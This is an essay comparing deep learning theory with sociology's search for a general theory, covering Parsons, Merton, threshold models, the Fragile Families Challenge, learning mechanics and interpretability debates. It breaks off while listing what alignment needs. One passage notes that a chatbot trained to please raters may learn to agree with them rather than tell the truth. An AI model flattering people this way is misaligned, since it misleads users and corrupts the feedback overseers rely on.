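In the mid-twentieth century, many American sociologists hoped to unite their field under one general theory. The leading candidate, from Talcott Parsons at Harvard, had an enormous range but no counterpart to the general equilibrium theorems in economics. Few sociologists still work with it.

### Parsons's four functions

In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), Parsons asked why people who pursue their own goals don't end up in constant conflict. He answered that they share values, which limit both the goals they choose and the means they use. In *The Social System* (1951), he developed this into a theory of how societies hold together. Children absorb the values around them until they want to do what others expect, and rewards and punishments make most of the others conform.

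In 1953 Parsons and his colleagues added the scheme that became best known. Every lasting social system, from a family to a country, has to perform four functions:

- Adaptation means getting resources from the surroundings. In a country, this is mainly the work of the economy.
- Goal attainment means choosing goals and organizing people to reach them, which is mainly the work of government.
- Integration means settling conflicts and keeping the parts working together, as courts do.
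- Pattern maintenance means passing on values and keeping people motivated, as families, schools and churches do.

Each part is a social system too, so it has the same four functions, and a theorist can divide it again. Parsons and Neil Smelser did this for the economy in 1956. Parsons wanted one set of concepts for economics, politics, psychology and sociology.

Suppose unemployment doubles in a country. A follower of Parsons can classify this as a failure of adaptation and expect it to strain the other functions, but can't use the scheme to predict whether people will riot, emigrate or vote for a new government. Any of these outcomes would fit the scheme afterwards. George Homans, a colleague of Parsons at Harvard, objected in 1964 that a theory must state how one thing changes with another, and that categories alone don't do this.

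Some of Parsons's narrower ideas lasted longer. He described illness as a social role in which other people excuse the patient from normal duties but expect her to try to get well and seek competent help. Medical sociologists used this idea for decades and found that it fits a broken leg better than a chronic disease.

### Mills's translation

The most famous attack came from C. Wright Mills, a sociologist at Columbia University. *The Sociological Imagination* (Mills, 2000), first published in 1959, quotes long passages from *The Social System* and translates them into plain English. One translation reads "People often share standards and expect one another to stick to them", then adds that society may be orderly to the extent that they do. Mills estimated that the 555 pages of *The Social System* would come to about 150 in translation.

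Mills's more serious complaint was that Parsons worked at such a general level that he could never get down to observation. Parsons also assumed that shared values hold societies together, which left little room for power. Mills described a galley whose rowers share none of their master's values but keep rowing because they can't leave. Similarly, many German socialists served as disciplined soldiers under the Kaiser while remaining Marxists. Societies can hold together through shared values, force or some mixture, and Mills thought researchers had to find out which in each case. He added that Parsons had trouble explaining why anyone breaks the rules or how societies change. Parsons himself had written that a general theory of change would probably never arrive.

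Mills was selective, and Parsons wrote a good deal about power in the 1960s, but this later work did not make Parsons's theory much easier to test. Mills also objected to the opposite extreme, in which sociologists mastered survey techniques and used them to collect unrelated and often trivial facts.

### Theories of the middle range

Robert Merton, one of Parsons's first students, proposed a way between these extremes in the late 1940s and expanded on it in 1968. *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range* (Merton, 1949) describes theories that lie between the working hypotheses of everyday research and attempts to explain all of social life. Such a theory starts from a simple idea, covers a limited class of behavior, and leads to hypotheses that researchers can test. One of his models was the study of air pressure in Boyle's time. If the atmosphere is a "sea of air", pressure should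 be lower at the top of a mountain than at the bottom, which someone can check by climbing up with a barometer.

Merton's main sociological example is the theory of reference groups, which starts from the idea that people judge their own situation by comparing themselves with others. The theory implies that a family with serious losses in a disaster may feel less deprived than one with smaller losses, if its neighbors have lost even more. Common sense suggests instead that the more a family loses, the more deprived it will feel. Allen Barton's 1963 review of disaster studies supported the theory. People with greater losses were more likely to feel better off than others, except for those who had lost the most.

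The same idea helped explain a puzzle from the Second World War. The US Army Air Corps promoted its men much faster than the military police did, but its men were less satisfied with their chances of promotion. They may have been comparing themselves with the many colleagues who had been promoted.

Merton points out that a middle-range theory can be consistent with several general theories. A sociologist can accept his account of reference groups and still follow either Marx or Parsons. This let sociologists who disagreed about the foundations work on the same problems, but it also meant their results did little to settle the disagreement.

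Robert Merton accepted general theory as a distant goal. He expected sociologists to gradually consolidate their special theories into broader ones that included them as special cases. He thought they were trying to produce an Einstein before they had a Kepler. He also thought they exaggerated the unity of physics, which was itself a collection of special theories that didn't fully fit together.

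### Did anyone consolidate them?

Merton's advice was popular with researchers, and Calhoun's *Robert K. Merton* (2010) calls him "the empirical researcher's theorist". The consolidation was less successful. Merton complained that sociology had many concepts but few confirmed theories. Sociologists never fully agreed on what counts as a middle-range theory, and Esser's *Theorien mittlerer Reichweite* calls the concept unnecessarily vague.

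The French sociologist Raymond Boudon showed in the 1970s what consolidation could look like on a small scale. He explained the promotion puzzle with a model of competition. Suppose there are 100 soldiers, that trying for promotion takes effort worth 1, and that a promotion is worth 4. Soldiers will compete as long as at least a quarter of the competitors can win:

| Promotions | Soldiers who compete | Soldiers who compete and fail |
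|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |

Increasing promotions from 5 to 20 creates 45 more disappointed soldiers, because better chances persuade more of them to compete. Once everyone is competing, further promotions reduce disappointment. The model may also help explain Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that discontent in France grew as conditions improved before the Revolution.

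In 1991 Boudon argued that Merton's middle-range theories were what other sciences simply call theories. A good one consolidates findings that had seemed unrelated. He thought it hopeless to look for one factor behind all social processes, or for a few concepts enough to analyze every society. On this view, consolidation happens but doesn't lead to a single general theory.

Peter Hedström and Petri Ylikoski gave a similar answer in 2010 on behalf of analytical sociology, a movement that explains a social pattern by its mechanism, that is, by how people's actions and their effects on one another produce it. They compare sociological knowledge to a growing toolbox of mechanisms, such as Boudon's competition, which researchers can adapt and combine. Sociologists then have the same difficulty as economists with many models, because they have to know which mechanism fits a case. Jon Elster, one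 of the movement's main influences, acknowledged that people often can't tell in advance which mechanism will operate. A threat may make someone give in or fight back, and either reaction is easy to explain afterwards.

### Coleman and Turner

Some sociologists kept working on general theory. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), James Coleman started from people who have interests and control resources. They give up control over things that matter less to them in exchange for control over things that matter more, as when legislators trade votes. The mathematical part of the book treats this as a market in which each person spends a fixed share of their wealth on each thing, like the baker and the cheesemaker in the first economic example. This makes the theory far more definite than Parsons's, but it assumes the special tastes that make such a market behave well.

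Coleman also described the steps he thought any explanation of a large-scale pattern needs. For example, Max Weber had argued that Protestantism encouraged the rise of capitalism. To show this, a sociologist has to explain how religious teaching changed people's values, how those values changed the way people worked and saved, and how those changes in behavior combined to produce a new economic system. Coleman thought sociologists usually neglected the last step.

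Jonathan Turner has defended a more traditional kind of general theory. He argues that Merton's strategy gave sociologists an excuse to produce separate theories of delinquency, marriage and so on without connecting them. He thinks they should state abstract laws directly. One principle he takes from the Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer is that growing populations have to divide into more specialized parts or risk disintegrating. In 1970, Peter Blau found a narrower version of this in American employment agencies. Larger agencies had more divisions and job titles, but each further increase in size added fewer of them.

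Turner is right that a law can be true even if other forces often hide its effects, as air resistance hides the law of falling bodies. But physicists can calculate air resistance. Spencer's principle gives a direction but no amount or date, so a defender can always say that a society that fails to specialize hasn't fallen apart yet.

### A riot that depends on one person

Coleman's last step, from individuals to the group, can be difficult even when everyone follows a known rule. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she will join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on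 until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, someone still breaks the first window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

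For any crowd, the share r that is rioting changes according to

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

where F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number of rioters crept up to about 6. When the standard deviation passed 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

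Because of chance, two cities with identical populations could also have very different histories of rioting. Suppose each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and 100 random residents gather in a square. In about 37% of such crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In about another 14%, exactly one person starts and nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, and the whole crowd riots less than 3% of the time.

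The basic model has no randomness, so anyone who knows all the thresholds can calculate the result exactly. But if a survey got one person's threshold wrong by 1, the forecast could be 100 rioters instead of 1. Knowing the rules is enough for a good forecast only if the outcome doesn't depend heavily on details that nobody can measure.

Real crowds may be less sensitive than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that Granovetter's paper did not test the model on data, and that he assumed people follow their thresholds exactly. They gave each person a probability of rioting instead:

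p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2 · (T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of the crowd already rioting. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, the two people with a threshold of 2 would each now have a 45% chance of joining at the next step, so the riot could easily spread past the gap.

Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds of 100 people whose thresholds were drawn from the bell curve with a standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, but not in the rest. With the random element, practically every crowd was rioting within 25 steps, so making individuals a little less predictable had made the group's behavior easier to predict. The effect was much weaker in crowds of 10. In some crowds with little interest in rioting, randomness made the outcome harder to predict because it occasionally set off a riot that would not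 otherwise have started.

An experiment with real people found that social influence can make outcomes less predictable. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They divided some participants into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The hits differed between groups, and one song came first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. Quality still mattered, since the songs that people liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly.

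### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik later helped organize a much larger test of prediction, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The organizers used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, tested the children, and visited their homes. The data included 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families and covered the children from birth to age 9.

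The organizers asked for predictions of six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for testing. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

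On the families kept for testing, the best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than guessing the average would give.

A simple benchmark with four variables gave predictions only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Expert knowledge didn't make much difference either. In *Predicting Layoff among Fragile Families*, a model based on earlier research into job loss did not do much worse than the best model that used data science techniques.

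The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The teams tended to fail on the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes. So a mistake by one team or a poor choice of method can't explain the result.

Researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues suggest that sociologists may understand less about children's lives than they thought, that prediction may be a poor measure of understanding, or that their theories may be correct but not explain why lives are hard to predict. These could all be true. Doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer but can't say which smokers will get it. Similarly, a sociologist can measure the average effect of an eviction on grades but not predict one child's grades. But the result counts heavily against the idea that hundreds of such findings together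 form a theory of how individual lives will turn out.

### Why individual lives resist prediction

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They divided prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose two children gave identical answers to every question, but one has a grade average of 2 and the other has 3. The best possible prediction for both is 2.5, which has an average squared error of 0.25. This is the irreducible error, the same quantity as the lowest achievable error in the economists' measure of completeness. A model that predicts 2.7 instead adds a learning error of 0.2 squared, or 0.04, for a total of 0.29.

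The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but after the last survey used for the predictions, her father died, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade point average that term was 1.75, while the best model had predicted 3.15. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbor had got her ready for school every morning when she was young, and the survey had no question about such neighbors.

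More data would not necessarily help. Surveying more families could reduce learning error but not irreducible error, and asking more questions might reduce irreducible error but would give models more to learn. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with just 1,000 variables would have 500,500 numbers to estimate if it included every pair of variables, and the challenge provided only 2,121 children to train on. This comparison isn't conclusive, because neural networks often generalize well with more weights than examples. But they do so when the data have patterns that training can find, and none of the 160 teams found strong ones here.

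The interviews can't show how much of the total error each source caused. Almost any life contains some event that could explain bad grades after the fact. To reduce the risk of reading too much into such events, the researchers had someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview. They did not find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

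Other data can give better results for some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports this result for essays written by British children born in 1958. Cognitive ability and education are probably easier to predict than an eviction because they depend less on single events. By contrast, *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports that the best of several models of individual lifespan had an R² of only 0.013. Most of that model's predictions were between 76 and 82 years.

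Averages are much easier to predict than individual lives. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average outcome well even when its members differ widely. A life insurer with 100,000 customers can forecast fairly accurately how many will die next year, although it has little idea which ones.

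## Is deep learning more like physics or like the social sciences?

Deep learning has the same split between averages and individual cases. Developers can often forecast a language model's loss, which is an average over a huge number of words, but not which tasks the model will master, let alone what it will tell a particular user. Whether the field resembles physics therefore depends partly on what a theory is supposed to predict. But some objects are also harder to study than others:

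| | Physics | Deep learning | Economics | Ecology | Sociology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do researchers know the basic rules? | Yes, in most areas | Yes, completely | No | Only very general ones | No |
| Can they repeat experiments? | Usually | Yes, except the most expensive training runs | Rarely | On a small scale | Rarely |
| Does the object react to theories about it? | No | Not directly, but developers do | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
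| Does it change faster than theory? | No | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| How much depends on particulars? | Little for a gas, a lot for the weather | Little for the loss, a lot for behavior | A lot | A lot | A lot |

A deep learning researcher can train the same network twice from the same starting weights and change a single example the second time, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice or rerun the British economy of the 1970s. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can also measure, copy and alter a language model's inner workings with a precision that is impossible for a brain. But repeating an experiment doesn't guarantee a general conclusion. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that small differences in code can change an algorithm's performance, and that rankings of algorithms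 often change in a new setup.

A network in training follows its update rule whether or not anyone has published a theory about it. But developers do react to theories, which causes a milder form of the problem Lucas found in economic policy. Nguyen gives the example of a test score that becomes a target. A chatbot trained to please the people who rate its answers may learn to agree with them instead of telling them the truth, and the ratings then no longer measure what they used to.

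Theorists also have to keep up with the engineers. When Jacot and colleagues published their theorem about fully connected networks in 2018, language researchers were already moving to transformers. But old networks, unlike past economies, can be recreated. Anyone can retrain an image classifier from 2012, so a theory can still be tested after engineers have moved on to newer networks.

### The case for learning mechanics

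Simon and colleagues base their optimism on the known equations of training, the ease of measuring everything, and five kinds of evidence. These are networks simple enough to solve exactly, infinite limits, simple measured laws, rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and universality, meaning that different networks behave in similar ways. The researchers match each kind of evidence to a tool that physicists use. For example, the solvable networks correspond to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use as a guide to more complicated atoms.

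They compare training settings to the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate by multiplying a fluid's density by its speed and the width of the pipe, then dividing by the fluid's viscosity. Water moving at 1 meter per second through a pipe 2 centimeters wide has a Reynolds number of about 20,000. Flow in a pipe usually becomes turbulent somewhere above 2,000, so engineers can predict that this flow will be turbulent even though they can't calculate the path of the water.

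Deep learning has a similar rule for batch size, the number of examples used for each step. If a developer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, ordinary gradient descent follows nearly the same path. To see why, take two steps with learning rate η, on batches with average slopes g₁ and g₂. If the weights hardly move in between, the total change is

−η · g₁ − η · g₂ = −2η · (g₁ + g₂)/2

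The right-hand side is one step on the two batches combined, with twice the learning rate. For Adam and similar methods, theorists have argued that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size, so that quadrupling the batch size doubles the learning rate.

Neural collapse is an empirical law about what happens inside a classifier at the end of training. The last hidden layer represents all images of a class by nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. Researchers reported this pattern in 2020, and a year later theorists showed that this arrangement has the lowest loss if training uses a common loss function and a little weight decay.

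The evidence for universality is more surprising. Two diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, produced nearly identical images from the same noise despite having very different architectures. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models, though Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. In physics, agreement between different systems is a sign that most details don't matter. Water near its critical point, where liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, follows the same laws as a magnet that is about to lose its magnetism.

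The analogy with physics is also looser than its vocabulary suggests. In a gas at a fixed temperature T, the probability of a state depends only on its energy E:

probability ∝ e^(−E/kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. The history of the gas makes no difference, which gives statistical mechanics much of its power. Theorists often treat a network's loss as its energy and the randomness of small batches as its temperature. Huang and Deng point out that the formula need not hold for networks, because the randomness is stronger in some directions than in others and depends on the data and the current weights. For example, once a network fits every training example exactly, every batch gives a slope of zero and the randomness vanishes, whereas thermal motion in a warm gas never stops. Physicists also study systems that never settle into equilibrium, but they have fewer general results about them.

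Simon and colleagues also answer several common doubts. One is that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that far more researchers now work on it, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Another is that language models are too complicated, to which they reply that theories of small parts can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. Both replies are reasonable, but ecologists and sociologists could have said the same about their own fields in 1970.

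### Few uses and a smaller goal

In his LessWrong review, *Quick paper review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan questioned whether learning mechanics would be a theory of deep learning as a whole. He also argued that theorists have mostly used it to reproduce facts that experimenters already knew. He accepted that μP is an exception, but thought engineers could have found it by experiment or with a very simple model. The engineers he had talked to said that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

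In the comments, Chan compared this record with research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. That research used small models and much simpler mathematics, but it led to sparse autoencoders, which separate the features. At least one leading AI company uses a version of them in its products. If he is right, a theory's mathematical depth does not reliably predict whether it will be useful.

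A few days later, in a comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan described himself as slightly more positive, at least about mean-field theory. He had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then learned that Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through untrained networks. Researchers in this tradition had built on one another's results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. Chan still thought theorists were far from explaining why networks generalize or which features they learn.

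The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob had helped persuade him with an analogy. Suppose that physicists before the Second World War had feared the sun would destroy the earth. They had rough idealizations, such as treating a star as a perfect radiator, and measurements that didn't fit them. They could solve the hydrogen atom but not most other matter, their theories held only in certain limits, and they could measure little more than which colors of light a material gives off or absorbs. None of this came close to explaining the sun, yet physicists got from there to modern particle physics. Vaintrob thinks that infinite-width limits, small solvable tasks and sparse autoencoders may be at a similar stage.

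Chan replied that physicists of the time knew a great deal about the sun. By 1925 Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin had worked out what its atmosphere is made of. Four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form, and in the 1920s Arthur Eddington argued that the sun gets its energy from this difference in mass. Astronomers also had charts relating stars' brightness to their temperature, and by the 1930s physicists had worked out two kinds of object a dying star can become.

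Chan thinks the scaling laws of deep learning are something like the charts, and its infinite limits are perhaps a crude version of the end states. But the theory has almost nothing like the composition of the sun or its source of energy, which would correspond to the mechanism by which training produces capable systems. He suggested a different precedent, Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century calculation that the sun was about 20 million years old, which was far too young to fit the fossil record. Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity or nuclear energy, and he couldn't have corrected his answer by doing more work with the physics he had.

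The analogy doesn't show whether deep learning theorists are closer to Eddington or to Kelvin. Chan thinks an ambitious theory should include a clear new insight, as relativity and quantum mechanics did, or else have impressive experimental results. He believes singular learning theory has such insights, including that many different weight settings can give the same function.

### Known rules and complicated results

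Deep learning's greatest advantage over the social sciences is that researchers know all the rules of the system they study, but this doesn't guarantee that they can predict what it will do. In 1970 the mathematician John Conway published the Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each turn, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Anyone can see the state of every cell and repeat any run exactly. Yet no general method can determine whether one pattern will ever lead to another, because some patterns work as computers.

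Many statistical regularities are still possible. In the Game of Life, a large grid that starts out random reliably settles down with about 3% of its cells alive. The game's average behavior is therefore predictable, although its details are unpredictable even when the rules are fully known.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and produce behavior that is hard to trace to any one of them. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte. An explanation short enough to keep in mind would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If it still captured everything important, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller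 model to begin with. Compression also tends to lose rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

In 2023, researchers at DeepMind published a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, they found a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but these explained the model's behavior less well when the format of the question changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott direct this argument at mechanistic interpretability. They recommend studying higher-level patterns, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. Simon and colleagues take much the same approach by looking for laws about averages over many weights. The argument therefore counts heavily against a short, complete account of any trained network, but hardly at all against a theory of loss curves.

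The rules of learning can also be simpler than their results. A programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, but after training, its millions of weights encode what many kinds of objects look like. The code is far easier to understand than the weights. Some neuroscientists suspect that the rules by which brains develop and learn may likewise be simpler than anything one finds by examining an adult brain. If so, a theory of learning could succeed completely while trained networks remained as hard to understand as before.

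Size alone doesn't make a network unintelligible, though. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections keep its activity within six dimensions, so six numbers can describe what all the neurons are doing at any moment. This network has no "max" or similar step, and researchers chose its connections to limit its activity in this way. Nobody knows how much of a language model's behavior can be described so briefly, and Nguyen thinks some of it may have no short description that people could understand.

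Nguyen adds that researchers often don't know at which level to look for an explanation. A biologist can usually tell whether a question is about molecules, cells or whole animals, but when a network does something odd, the cause may be individual neurons, the way layers interact, the optimizer, the training data, or several of these.

### Patchwork sciences

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, describe economics, psychology, medicine, biology and chemistry as "patchwork sciences". These fields have no small set of laws for the outcomes they measure, so researchers keep a collection of theories and choose between them case by case. Economists, for example, have a standard theory of how people weigh the present against the future and a newer one that allows for poor self-control. A lot of evidence supports the newer theory, but it has not replaced the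 standard one, and the same economist may use both.

Part of their explanation is that researchers can't measure everything that matters. They write an outcome as

y = g(x, z)

where x stands for everything researchers measure and z for everything they don't. A theory can use only x. If z differs between two countries, the same theory will work better in one than in the other, even if its account of x is right. Mullainathan and Rambachan expect this to be permanent.

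A deep learning researcher who has a network's code, data, starting weights and random choices has everything that affects the result. Unknown outside influences are therefore no reason to expect a patchwork of narrow theories, rather than a general one, for networks trained in the laboratory. They are a reason to expect one for commercial models, because companies rarely publish their training data and nobody can list in advance what users will type.

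A patchwork can also arise when the basic law is known, as in chemistry. The Schrödinger equation governs the behavior of molecules, but chemists usually predict reactions with rules of thumb about which atoms attract electrons and which bulky groups get in the way. Computational chemists often calculate approximate solutions to the equation, so Mullainathan and Rambachan exaggerate when they write that no chemist uses it to predict reactions. But the amount of computation needed rises quickly with the size of the molecule, and chemists still use the rules of thumb after a century of quantum mechanics.

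Deep learning theory currently looks much like economics, with different models for different situations. Theorists can use the neural tangent kernel for some kinds of fine-tuning, μP for learning rates and the central flow for full-batch training. They can often check whether a theory applies, whereas an economist choosing between two models of a labor market rarely has such a direct test. For example, the kernel theory should work if the weights hardly move and the kernel stays constant during training.

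### A theory of data

Some researchers think theorists should have focused on the data. If very different architectures learn similar things from the same data, the data may explain most of what they learn. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland argues that data matter more than computing power or memory, because data determine a model's values as well as its abilities.

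A commenter under Chan's review supported this view with an example from physics. Almost any collection of weakly interacting molecules behaves like a gas, but the force needed to break a metal bar can depend on tiny flaws in that particular bar. The commenter suggested that the successes of deep learning theory so far are mostly like the gas laws. How well a model applies what it has learned to a new task depends on what the task has in common with the training data, and theorists have no good way to measure that. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but there is no accepted way to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions.

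Chan replied that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing however much data it gets. He also asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to be more useful than the theory of learning that had disappointed them. A successful explanation in terms of data may not exist either.

Simon and colleagues want both theories and regard a theory of data as part of learning mechanics. So far researchers have found some statistical patterns that many kinds of data share. In most languages, for example, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. Cagnetta and colleagues used two other patterns measured in text to predict how fast loss falls as the amount of data grows.

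The writer of *Thoughts on learning mechanics* hasn't yet seen a satisfying theory of data. The closest work the writer knows of studies single-index models, in which the answer depends on the inputs only through one combination of them:

y = g(w · x)

Here x is the list of inputs, w gives the weight of each input in the combination, and g is a curve. For instance, a building's heating needs might depend on temperature, wind and sunshine only through how cold it feels outside. Theorists have worked out how the shape of g affects the difficulty of finding w. The model captures the idea that only a few features of the data matter, but it is far from a theory of natural language.

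The comparison with the social sciences is also most literal for language models, because they learn largely from what people have written about their lives and societies. To predict in detail what a model will write about a strike, a theorist would have to know how people write about strikes, which depends on how strikes go and who describes them. Sociologists and economists study those questions. If their fields have no general theory, a theory of everything a language model has learned would seem to require a general social theory that nobody has.

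Physicists avoid a similar problem by treating some facts as inputs. Newton's laws don't explain Jupiter's mass, but an astronomer can measure it and calculate the planet's orbit. A theory of deep learning could likewise take measurements of the training text as given. This works well if a few measurements are enough, as they are for predicting the slope of a loss curve. Predicting a model's opinions about strikes might require measuring most of what the training text says about strikes, and the theory would then save little work.

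### Fields that did find a theory

Economics, ecology and sociology are in this comparison because they have no agreed general theory, so we can't use them to estimate how often searches for one fail. Simon and colleagues' list has the opposite bias, because it consists of physical laws that someone later explained.

Thermodynamics started out in a position much like that of deep learning today. Engineers had been building steam engines by trial and error for more than a century when Sadi Carnot asked in 1824 how efficient any such engine could be. In the form that later physicists gave to his answer, the limit is

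maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvins. An engine that takes in heat at 100 degrees Celsius (373 kelvins) and releases it at 20 degrees (293 kelvins) can turn at most 21% of the heat into work. This holds for any engine, whatever its design or the fluid inside it. The price of this generality is that the formula is no help with the shape of a piston.

Genetics is a more encouraging example for anyone who thinks biology is too messy for general laws. When Gregor Mendel crossed hybrid peas, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of almost exactly 3 to 1. He explained this by assuming that each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one of them at random. A seed is wrinkled only if both its copies are the wrinkled kind, which happens a quarter of the time. Mullainathan and Rambachan point out that Mendel proposed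 a new quantity, which nobody could yet observe, rather than fitting the known facts more closely. Biologists later learned to measure it. But even with an animal's entire genome, geneticists still can't calculate how the animal will behave.

A fairer sample would include every subject that had many regularities but no theory in, say, 1800. Heat, electricity, heredity and the chemical elements have since gained theories. Meteorologists know the equations for the weather but can't forecast individual storms more than about two weeks ahead. The study of prices and the study of societies still have no general theory. Nobody seems to have counted the successes and failures properly, and the result would depend on how one divides up the subjects. In the successful cases, researchers found a quantity or unit, such as energy or the gene, that let them ignore most other details, usually by giving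 up on predicting everything. Loss may be such a quantity for deep learning, but no one has yet found one for a model's behavior.

### Could AI find the theory?

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If proofs were the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning, the theory could arrive soon. Mullainathan and Rambachan call mathematics a "closed" science because its rules are fixed and the difficulty is in searching for a proof, much as a chess program searches for a move. Some problems in deep learning theory are of this kind, such as proving that training raises the sharpness of realistic networks, or working out how wide a network has to be for Chizat and Bach's result to hold. AI may well solve such problems.

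Other problems are not ready for a proof. Simon and colleagues list ten open directions for the field, and in at least five of them somebody has to choose the right concept first:

- which properties of natural data matter for learning
- what kind of simplicity networks prefer
- what a "feature" is
- what it means for a finite network to approximate an infinite one
- how to measure whether two networks have similar representations

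*Thoughts on learning mechanics* gives a historical example of the difference. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein did. Einstein's contribution was to interpret that mathematics as a fact about space and time, which helped him reach general relativity.

A recent collaboration in particle physics divided the work in a similar way, with a human choosing the framework and an AI supplying the complicated details. Physicists have made dozens of proposals for precisely defining the part of their standard theory in which left and right are not equivalent. One physicist picked an approach that Martin Lüscher had worked out for a simpler case in 1998, and extended it with the help of OpenAI's model Astra. In the blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Peter Woit calls the result a modest advance. This is only one case, and an AI system could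 propose frameworks too.

AI can also be very useful without producing a theory. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was a major breakthrough, but Mullainathan and Rambachan know of no new theory of protein folding that anyone has extracted from it. They suggest that scientists may one day store their understanding in trained models instead of equations. For deep learning, this would mean using one network that people can't fully explain to predict the behavior of another.

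Their own research offers a more direct way for AI to help with concepts. They trained a flexible model on people's choices between gambles, then had a program search for the simplest choices where the model's predictions contradicted expected utility theory. The program rediscovered the Allais paradox, a counterexample that the economist Maurice Allais constructed by hand in 1953. It also found new counterexamples, which experiments with people confirmed. A similar program could look for the smallest network that contradicts a theory of training. Deep learning is especially well suited to this because an AI system can train the network and check the result, whereas economists have to recruit people and chemists have to mix chemicals.

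Simon and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that AI working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expected experts to remain closely involved. That prediction is less safe now, because some recent proofs have needed little human guidance. They also argued that overseeing AI systems will require a theory that people can understand, whether humans or AI discover it.

AI is speeding up engineering as well as theory. If AI systems design new architectures and training methods faster than they explain the old ones, the gap between practice and theory could grow even as theory advances faster. Theories that depend on the details of one architecture would lose the most relevance. A result that holds for any architecture, as Carnot's theorem holds for any heat engine, would still apply.

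## What does alignment need from a theory, and could a partial one supply it?

Companies are deploying powerful models long before anyone has a general theory of deep learning. Whether partial theories are enough for alignment depends on what people want from them. Suppose a bank trains a language model to answer customers and move money between their accounts. Its engineers might want:

- a forecast of what training will produce, such as whether a model that has seen 10,000 examples of refusing to help thieves will also refuse requests unlike any of the examples
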